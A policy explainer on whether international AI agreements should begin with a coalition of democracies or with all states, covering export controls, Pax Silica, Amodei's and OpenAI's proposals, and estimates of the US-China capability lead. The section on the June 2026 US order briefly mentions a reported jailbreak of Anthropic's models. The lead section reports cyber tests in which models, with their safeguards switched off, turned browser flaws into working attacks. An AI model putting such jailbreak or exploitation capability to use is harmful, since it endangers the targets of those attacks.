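# The order of international AI agreements: democracies first or all states first

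## What the dispute is about

An international AI agreement is a set of promises between governments about the most capable AI systems, such as to tell one another about accidents or to test models in the same way before companies release them. Governments disagree about who should make such promises first. Supporters of the coalition-first view want allied democracies to agree among themselves, keep their technology ahead of China's, and bring in other states afterwards. The inclusive-first view favors a body open to every state, including China, from the start. Leading advocates on both sides eventually want a worldwide agreement, but the order in which states join may affect who writes the rules and whether the latecomers ever join.

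### Models, chips and export controls

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is no longer one in 2026. Governments agreed on roughly this meaning in November 2023, in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. A handful of companies build these models, and supporters and critics of American policy agree that the leading ones are American and Chinese. Even The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which attacks the idea of a race that one country can win, assumes that these companies are far ahead of the rest of the world.

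Training and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, which comes from advanced chips. No country makes those chips alone. Nvidia and AMD design them in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, Samsung supplies memory from South Korea, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the circuits.

Ownership of the finished computers is more lopsided. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report a UN panel's figures showing that the United States accounts for about 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for everyone else. American and Chinese companies also run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that outside organisations use for AI work, and more than 150 countries have no such centres, according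 to International Telecommunication Union figures cited by Camelli and de Mooij (2026) in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Norway, which has no frontier developer of its own, funded their paper. Middle powers, the states that have influence over AI rules but no developers to match the American and Chinese ones, would therefore be subject to rules about computers they mostly do not own.

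Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or models to certain countries. The United States uses them to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The aim is to preserve a lead, which in this debate means how far the leading state's AI is ahead of a rival's, usually measured in the months the rival needs to match a capability. *2028* (2026), by the American developer Anthropic, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and the controls "incredibly successful". Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back, so it stands to gain from tighter controls. Because the supply chain runs through several countries, the United States needs the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and others to apply similar limits, which alone gives it a reason to want a coalition.

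### From Bletchley to Shanghai, 2023 to 2025

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was inclusive, with 28 countries and the European Union taking part, including the United States and China. In their declaration, which New Zealand joined in October 2024, the participants resolved to identify risks of shared concern and develop domestic policies in response, but they created no institution and took on no duty that anyone could check.

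China was not part of the next step, a network of AI safety institutes. These are public offices whose technical staff evaluate frontier models, and the British and American governments had announced theirs around the time of the summit. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the network at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and its members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

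That membership does not match a military alliance. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement in Seoul and looked like candidates, but Washington then announced Kenya as the last member for the time being. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British member, the AI Security Institute (2026), still lists the same ten members.

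Two wider proposals came within about a month of each other in 2025. On 26 July the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. The state-owned China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that the government promised "open, inclusive and equitable" development and governance. China has its own interests in the proposal, because a founder and host gets a large say in the agenda and Beijing is the main target of the American export controls. The host city's announcement, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), reports that representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. That is less than a sixth of the UN's 193 members, so this organization also began as a coalition.

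On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. It produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, lasts up to two days, and governments use it to exchange information and views. Both deal only with non-military AI, which leaves out the uses that worry rival governments most.

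### Four kinds of work for an international body

None of these bodies can compel a government to do anything. Trust is part of the reason, because some of the useful things an international body might do require far more of it than others.

Reporting requires the least of states. A reporting body receives accounts of serious incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes harm above an agreed threshold or comes close to doing so. It might also receive accounts of dangerous capabilities that developers find in tests. A state that reports reveals something about its weaknesses, but it still decides what the report says.

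Standard-setting means agreeing on how to test a model or what precautions a developer must take. Each state then applies the standard at home and has to believe that the others are doing the same, since otherwise its companies bear a cost that their competitors avoid. Shortly before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommended that the network work on standards and suggested that members begin with safety frameworks, the written plans in which companies set out how they will handle dangerous models.

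Verification is checking, without relying on trust, that a state or company is doing what it promised. It still takes some trust, because a government that no longer has to take its rival's word must instead let outsiders near its own secrets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, asks every frontier company to admit outside evaluators with "employee-like access" who would check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to doing so. A government might be happy to have such a team from its own country inside a national company, but it would be much more hesitant if the team included a rival's nationals. The record in other fields is also discouraging. In 2001, after a decade of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft system for verifying compliance with the treaty against biological weapons.

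Enforcement requires the largest commitment, because members give somebody else the power to penalise them or to stop a product. Jordan Ryan, who writes regularly on United Nations reform, argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) that a body with broad membership should have authority to certify the most dangerous AI systems and, where necessary, restrict them. He brings up the 2001 failure himself and takes it as a reason to start designing verification early.

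Existing bodies are at the low end of this scale, whether or not China belongs to them. Camelli and de Mooij call the UN Dialogue a "non-negotiating format" and hope it will grow into a process that produces disclosure thresholds and a common framework for testing frontier models. The network of institutes is about a twentieth of the UN's size and has no Chinese member, yet its participants exchange measurement methods and do not inspect one another. A small club of friendly governments may find it easier to make deeper commitments, but this one has not yet done so.

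### Three meanings of "first"

"Democracies first" most plainly means that democracies should join an agreement earlier than other states. Amodei takes this position in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he proposes a coalition that starts with "ideologically aligned democracies" and grows in steps, ideally until the whole world has joined. This position does not rule out talks with China while the coalition is still small.

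"First" can also mean that no global body should be created until the lead is secure. This argument depends on leverage, the ability to get concessions because the other side wants something you have or fears falling further behind. If a lead provides leverage, a government that builds a global institution before its lead is secure will get worse terms, perhaps permanently, so it should wait.

Few authors defend that conclusion outright. Anthropic comes closest, calling a lead over the Chinese Communist Party a "fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states. This is a weaker claim than saying that talks require a lead. In the same paper, the company supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts, though it holds that such dialogue goes best when the United States is far ahead. In September 2026 Amodei listed coordination among democracies and coordination with authoritarian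 governments as separate steps that "do not need to be taken strictly in order". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then described his aim as working with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". President Trump puts more weight on the lead than Anthropic or Amodei does, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*), but he was arguing against slowing American development, not about when to found an institution.

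The remaining meaning is that the coalition writes the rules and others accept them later. Amodei's June proposal includes this too, since he would admit less aligned countries once they are "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Anthropic expects the political systems that build the most advanced AI to shape its rules, and it wants those systems to be democracies. Ryan objects to the coalition writing the rules because he doubts that it would have legitimacy, the accepted right of an institution to make rules, if the countries expected to comply had no part in drafting them. An institution can also earn legitimacy because its rules work well, and a defender of the coalition would use that argument.

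One of these claims can be true without the others. A coalition could meet early and then let each new member reopen the text, so it would come first without being the sole author. A universal body could open tomorrow and still adopt testing standards that a few governments with the necessary laboratories had drafted. A lead is technological, so the United States could have one with no coalition agreement, or lose it while an agreement was in force. The claims also depend on different evidence, since the condition can be checked against how rivals behave when they fall behind, and authorship against whether states obey rules that others wrote.

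### Four possible orders

One alternative to coalition-first and inclusive-first is for Washington and Beijing to negotiate with each other before anyone else, since their companies build nearly all the systems in question. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rational American response was collaboration. They argue more for cooperation between the two powers than for a particular sequence, but a bilateral deal is the natural starting point for that cooperation. Kumari raises the concern that countries outside the U.S.-China contest would have less influence over the rules.

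Governments can also pursue several tracks at once. Those at Bletchley endorsed something like this for scientific research, welcoming multilateral, plurilateral (among a limited group) and bilateral work. The European Union now does this. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of states that tries to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI, while continuing to develop its own rules and data centres. Yurieva, in *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, describes this as taking part in one coalition while keeping enough autonomy to build another centre of influence. The Union also belongs to the network of institutes and spoke at the UN Dialogue. It has an interest in staying involved in all of these tracks because it wants both access to American technology and a market governed by its own law.

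| Order | Who agrees at the start | A current advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition first | Allied democracies, with other states joining as they meet the standards | Amodei, in his proposal of June 2026 |
| All states first | Every state that wishes to take part, through the United Nations | Ryan |
| Washington and Beijing first | The two governments whose companies lead the field | Goldstein and Salib |
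| Several tracks at once | Different groups for different tasks, in parallel | The European Union, by its conduct, as Yurieva describes it |

Amodei's later essays would fit the bottom row almost as well as the top one. How much he and Ryan disagree depends on the task. Ryan wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set reporting standards, and Amodei has applauded the incident hotline the White House arranged with Beijing in September 2026. They differ more over chips. Amodei would share them inside the coalition and deny them to adversaries, whereas Ryan thinks democracies weaken their claim to make rules when they design governance to exclude others.

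## A coalition of democracies as the first step

Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, contains the fullest current plan for starting with democracies. Most of the essay is about American domestic policy, and the coalition appears only in the last of its five main sections. Amodei describes the coalition as a "coordinated internationalization" of the policies he recommends in the other four, so those sections describe much of what the coalition's members would agree to.

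### Six functions and a rule for growth

One function of the coalition would be to control the chip supply chain, sharing chips and chipmaking equipment with some countries and denying them to others. Amodei credits export controls with much of the American lead. He wants Congress to tighten them, calls two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good start, and asks allied governments to consider similar laws.

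Members would also coordinate their safety rules. Amodei wants the United States to regulate AI roughly as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. If other members adopted compatible rules, companies would duplicate less work and regulators could learn from one another.

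The other four functions are sharing AI's economic benefits, mutual defence, rejection of AI-powered repression, and cooperation on employment and economic stability. Benefit-sharing could include common procedures for approving medicines. For defence, members would share intelligence and ensure that together they produced enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing. Rejecting repression would affect members' domestic policy most, because each would need safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States. These include banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and ending government surveillance that uses personal data bought in bulk from private companies.

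As the coalition admitted less aligned countries, each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei does not say who would judge whether an applicant met the standards, or what would happen to a member that later broke them.

He is also unclear about who would lose access to chips. In one sentence he would deny the supply chain to everyone outside the coalition, and in another only to "adversaries". The difference matters to a country like Brazil, which is on working terms with both Washington and Beijing. If the coalition denied chips to all outsiders, Brazil would have a strong reason to join and a legitimate grievance if it could not. If only adversaries were denied chips, Brazil could keep buying them and would have much less reason to accept the coalition's standards.

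### Earlier versions

The idea is older than today's frontier models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a strategy for American alliances on AI soon after the United States decided to join the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum founded in 2020. CSET recommended that allies limit China's access to chipmaking equipment, pool their research and set global norms together. It calculated that the United States and its allies accounted for more than two-thirds of the world's research and development.

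The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by a former chief executive of Google, delivered its final report in 2021. One chapter, *A Favorable International Technology Order*, recommended an "Emerging Technology Coalition" of like-minded countries that would coordinate policy in seven areas, including technical standards, joint research, data-sharing, export controls and training. The commission's concerns were partly commercial. It worried that Western firms would lose market share and that China would gain leverage over countries that bought Chinese digital infrastructure.

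More was at stake in three 2024 essays, which held that AI might surpass human abilities within years. *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who was then starting an AI investment firm, proposed that a close alliance of democracies build superintelligence together, as Britain and the United States had agreed to do with the atomic bomb in 1943. Other states, including non-democracies, could share the peaceful benefits if they gave up building their own. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* was named after Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. O'Keefe wanted members to regulate their own frontier AI, spread its benefits, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting them. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed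 an "entente strategy", in which democracies would first gain military superiority through AI and then offer its benefits to a widening circle of countries. His 2026 essay keeps that bargain but puts much more weight on safety testing and on limits to what members may do to their own citizens.

### The argument in five steps

Amodei does not number his premises, but the case for the coalition runs roughly as follows:

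1. Advanced AI will decide which states have military and economic power.
2. Authoritarian states would use it for repression that is severe and hard to reverse.
3. Like-minded states can agree faster than the whole world can, and on more.
4. If membership brings benefits and staying outside has costs, other states will want to join.
5. International coordination should therefore begin with a coalition of democracies.

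To show how much power is at stake, Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could, for example, assign 10 million of them to military strategy and another 10 million to making drones. He thinks a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. He expects such systems only if AI keeps improving with added compute for another year or two, as it has for over a decade.

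A skeptic could accept the forecast and still doubt that the geniuses would win a war, since drones also require factories, materials and energy. Amodei's plan for mutual defence covers manufacturing, so he is not assuming that software is enough. The comparison with swordsmen is weaker because it uses a three-year gap. If the real gap is months, the leader may have too little time to turn better models into better weapons. A defender could drop the comparison and argue only that governments will care who leads in AI, even if it is just one of several sources of power. But the more decisive AI is, the more allies also have to fear from depending on the United States.

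Amodei worries that AI could replace people who might refuse to take part in repression. Soldiers sometimes object to unlawful orders that a fully automated drone army might obey. He also expects that AI will be able to infer the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information. One objection is that controls on frontier chips come too late to prevent much of this. According to NSCAI, Chinese firms had already supplied surveillance and "smart-city" technology to hundreds of cities worldwide by 2021. The reply is that these older systems still need many officials to watch the screens and act on what they see, while the systems Amodei fears would need few.

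The objection that democracies could misuse AI in the same way is harder to answer. Amodei largely agrees with it. His warnings about drone armies and surveillance appear in a civil liberties section mainly about the United States, and he adds that companies might seize power too. This is why he makes safeguards a condition of membership. He writes that the most powerful nations should be democracies "or at least" that there should be strong protections against AI-driven repression. That wording makes safeguards matter more than elections. The United States would not yet pass such a test because, by Amodei's own account, American law still lets the government buy personal data in bulk for surveillance.

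There is some recent evidence that like-minded states agree quickly. Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. ITIF also counts 35 countries that signed a separate statement on AI policy. But the statement commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Amodei's plan is close to the opposite, since he wants members to adopt mandatory testing and give governments the power to block a model.

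Democracies also differ among themselves, since the European Union has a binding AI law and the United States has no federal equivalent. They still seem to start closer together than the UN's full membership does, especially on matters that require secrecy, such as intelligence and joint defence. This suggests that the premise of common ground is stronger for defence and supply chains than for safety rules.

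Pax Silica also provides evidence on whether benefits draw countries in. The United Arab Emirates joined at the beginning of 2026, and by April it was holding the first meeting of a joint working group on AI with the United States, as The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports. It will also host a planned five-gigawatt AI campus, which the two governments announced in 2025. Yet joining has not stopped the Emirates from hedging. They are building their own AI infrastructure partly to depend less on other countries, according to Mother Jones' *Trump blocks foreigners from using Anthropic's latest AI tech* (2026). Countries outside the group also have an alternative in the Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai, which started with slightly more signatories than Pax Silica had a month later.

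China is the hardest country to attract, because it would have to give up AI-powered repression, and the Communist Party would probably see that as a threat to its rule. Incentives strong enough to persuade a hesitant middle power may not persuade China. Amodei accepts that some regimes may never join, but argues that the coalition would still put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them. That is a reason to form a coalition, but without those regimes it would not lead to the worldwide agreement that was supposed to follow.

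The case for starting with democracies is stronger for some tasks than for others. Sharing chips with allies while denying them to rivals requires a line between members and outsiders, and so does mutual defence. Safety rules do not obviously need one. Amodei says they will work better if countries coordinate, because regulators can learn from one another, and that reasoning seems to apply to Chinese regulators too. His best reply is that a few governments that are ready to act should not wait for the rest, because policy is at least a year behind the technology and public alarm has created a chance to act that may not last. This is a good reason to start a coalition soon, but it does not justify delaying a wider body if other diplomats can work on one at the same time.

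### Which countries would qualify

Amodei does not define a democracy. Using existing ratings would be simplest, but it would exclude countries that a chip coalition can hardly do without. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, has classed Singapore and India as "partly free" for several years. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Israel.

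Pax Silica has since admitted countries that are not democracies under any common definition. On 15 November 2026, ten of its participants signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology, and the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among them. Both are hereditary monarchies in which elections do not decide who governs, and Freedom House rates both "not free". The other signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The European Union, which had joined Pax Silica in June, did not sign.

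The declaration's preamble bases the partnership on sovereignty, security and prosperity, but not on democracy. Signatories agree to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control" and to set up working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security, five of which have been proposed so far. Members can meet these conditions without changing how they treat their citizens.

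A supporter of Amodei's plan could answer that Pax Silica never claimed to be a coalition of democracies, and that the Gulf states have money and energy that AI companies need. Amodei himself would also admit less aligned countries once they accepted the safeguards. But it matters when they get advanced chips, which are among the most valuable benefits the coalition can offer. If a monarchy can get chips by promising to guard them well, the coalition has less left to trade for limits on surveillance. Keeping the Gulf states out is also risky, since they might turn to Chinese suppliers instead. American policy so far has been to bring them in, which makes the existing coalition larger and richer but weakens its claim to stand for democracy.

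Even the list of allies is not entirely settled. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counts the Netherlands, home of ASML, as a member, but ITIF does not include it among the founding signatories.

### Whether allies can rely on the leading state

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to the company's statement in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company turned both models off for everyone. The law firm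 Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

Anthropic said the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reports the company's claims that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the flaws exposed by the demonstration were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. It had filed to sell shares to the public that month, and it had been in open conflict with the Trump administration since February, when the government barred federal agencies from using its products. In that dispute, Amodei had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons,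 two of the uses that his essay says democracies should restrict.

Allies cared less about the reasons for the order than about its scope, which made no exception for them. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its release, but British customers still lost access. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the episode raised the issue of technological sovereignty, and he pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, a report on the Estonian technology site am.ee.

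The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, so the restriction lasted 18 days. A defender of the coalition could say that the scare was short and happened because no agreement required Washington to treat allies differently. A treaty that guaranteed access would give allies something to invoke next time, but Amodei's essay does not include such a guarantee. It promises free sharing of chips and chipmaking equipment, while on models it offers only a faster spread of AI's economic benefits. Since each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, the United States could issue the same order again.

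Older evidence of allies' trust in the United States is of limited help. In a survey by CSET, 80 per cent of officials from more than a dozen allied and partner countries said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. But CSET ran the survey years before Washington cut allies off from an American model, and before the Trump administration's recent disputes with European governments. The Elcano Royal Institute now thinks that American strategy treats a divided Europe as easier to manage, and that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining position.

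### OpenAI's narrower proposal

On 1 July, the day after the Commerce Department lifted its order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in the Financial Times for an American-led forum that would set AI safety standards and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) also reports his view that no single country should dominate AI. Altman's forum would reward members with the technology itself, rather than mainly with chips as Amodei proposes.

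OpenAI published a more detailed plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September, two days before Altman addressed the UN Security Council. One heading reads "The United States should lead", and another calls for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. The plan pays particular attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. OpenAI says that a fully autonomous version "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

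OpenAI would work through national AI safety institutes and similar offices, including those in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a report in a Greek trade publication. The American partner would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office. China is not on the list. In May, however, OpenAI had expressed support for an American-led global body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg story. The September plan also came out just after American and Chinese officials had discussed notifying each other of serious AI incidents, according to Curi's *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI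 proposes new ways to track* (2026). OpenAI's starting group therefore looks like a coalition of friendly countries, but the company has not made democracy a condition of joining.

OpenAI's plan also requires much less of participants than Amodei's. The standards would cover how to measure capabilities, assess risks and classify incidents, and each government would decide whether to put them into law. OpenAI says they would not create a licensing system, a mandatory review before release or an approval process for models. Amodei wants mandatory testing before release and a government with the power to block a model. His coalition would also deny chips to adversaries and hold members to rules about surveillance, while the accounts of OpenAI's plan mention neither. OpenAI's version is therefore easier to join, and countries that could not meet Amodei's standards on civil liberties could still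 use the same tests. However, a country could take part for years without changing how it regulates AI.

Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety regulation. Binding rules would come from each country's own law, while international arrangements would stay technical.

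Anthropic and OpenAI would both gain from the arrangements they favor. Amodei's coalition would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, spare the company from many conflicting rules, and give member governments a reason to buy more AI for defence. But his proposals could also hurt Anthropic, since a regulator could block its models, so his position is harder to explain by profit alone. OpenAI would avoid delays from licensing and approvals. In its policy agenda, it also supports overriding state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework exists. OpenAI wants its international standards to cover both closed models and open ones, which anyone can download, and many of its Chinese competitors release open models.

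OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to binding limits. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared standards that would cap how far AI systems can exceed human abilities and require developers to show adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they left open how anyone would enforce the caps and what role governments would have.

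## How large the lead is and how it is lost

Plans for a coalition of democracies assume that its members are ahead of China in AI and can stay ahead. The United States leads on most measures, but the size of its lead depends on the measure, and many estimates come from companies and governments with a stake in the result.

### Four kinds of lead

A country leads in capability if its best models can do things that a rival's cannot, and in compute if its companies have more computing power for training and running models. It leads in adoption if its own businesses and public offices use AI more, and in distribution if more of the rest of the world runs on its models and hardware. Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028* ranks capability first because better models also attract more users. But it warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply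 abroad.

In one scenario Anthropic describes for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, and China still makes too few advanced chips. Yet Huawei and Alibaba data centres are common in poorer countries, where they run models that are cheap and good enough. China would then be ahead in distribution across much of the world.

Most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models for free, which has made those models popular everywhere, including in the United States, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

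Adoption is harder to compare. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users and ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users, but ChatGPT's users live all over the world, so these figures are a poor measure of how much either country uses AI at home. Government plans are not a good guide either. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot use that power for AI without advanced chips.

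### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures the capability lead in months using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and calculates how long it had been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four months to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

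This method gives the age of the American model that China has just matched, not how long China will need to match the newest one. Epoch also dates models by their public release, which probably makes the lead look smaller than it is, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason, though that is the author's personal estimate.

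Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, and finds that the average gap has been four months since January 2026. This is not an updated estimate of China's lag, because some open-weight models are American, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The two gaps have been similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. If Chinese companies kept their best models to themselves, as Anthropic thinks they are starting to do, open models could fall further behind even if China did not.

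Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also compared open models with closed ones in July 2026, but only on cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. The gap was closer to seven months on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and it warns that its findings cannot support conclusions about other capabilities. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* nevertheless presented the estimate as a sign that Chinese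 AI in general was closing the gap.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced that same month, shows how much the measured lead depends on the test. It took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours. Moonshot also published results on 35 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. It did much worse in joint testing by the British and American governments, published as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test asked models to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models scored 76.2 per cent and Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The American models gained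 full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results from them.

The American partner in that test, the Commerce Department's CAISI, has also produced the most detailed official estimate of China's lag across several subjects. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, puts DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the frontier. Using a method from school testing, CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It fitted this formula to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas. On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4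 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high.

DeepSeek's own test results suggested that its model was only about two months behind. The estimates differ largely because of the choice of tests. On one public mathematics exam, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a software test that CAISI built and kept private, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, so the private tests are probably more reliable. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. But CAISI is not neutral, because its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

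The mathematics scores also show why a gap in points doesn't measure how far ahead a model is in time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models were only about 3 per cent behind. The Chinese government owns the newspaper and wants the American controls to look futile, but the figure may still be correct. On an easy test, two models can be only three points apart even if one is months ahead.

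Rankings can change within weeks. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and had fallen to ninth by mid-September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November the top American model scored 65 on that index and the top Chinese model 47. It also cites an Epoch estimate that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the overall gap could grow to nine months. Some of the apparent change may come from tests that Artificial Analysis had just added, on which Chinese models do worse.

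### Anthropic's case for a 12-to-24-month lead

Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could have a much longer lead by 2028 if they act soon: "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". It asks the US government to close gaps in the chip controls, including smuggling, the use of American chips in data centres outside China, and sales of chipmaking equipment. It also wants the government to punish companies that train models on the outputs of American ones without permission, a practice called distillation, and to make clear in law that this is illegal. Finally, it wants the government to promote American chips and models abroad. Anthropic would gain from all three measures, partly because it loses business to companies that copy its models and wants to sell more of its own in other countries.

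The paper supports its case with two forecasts about compute from other studies. The first, based on a comparison of product plans, is that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The second is that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions.

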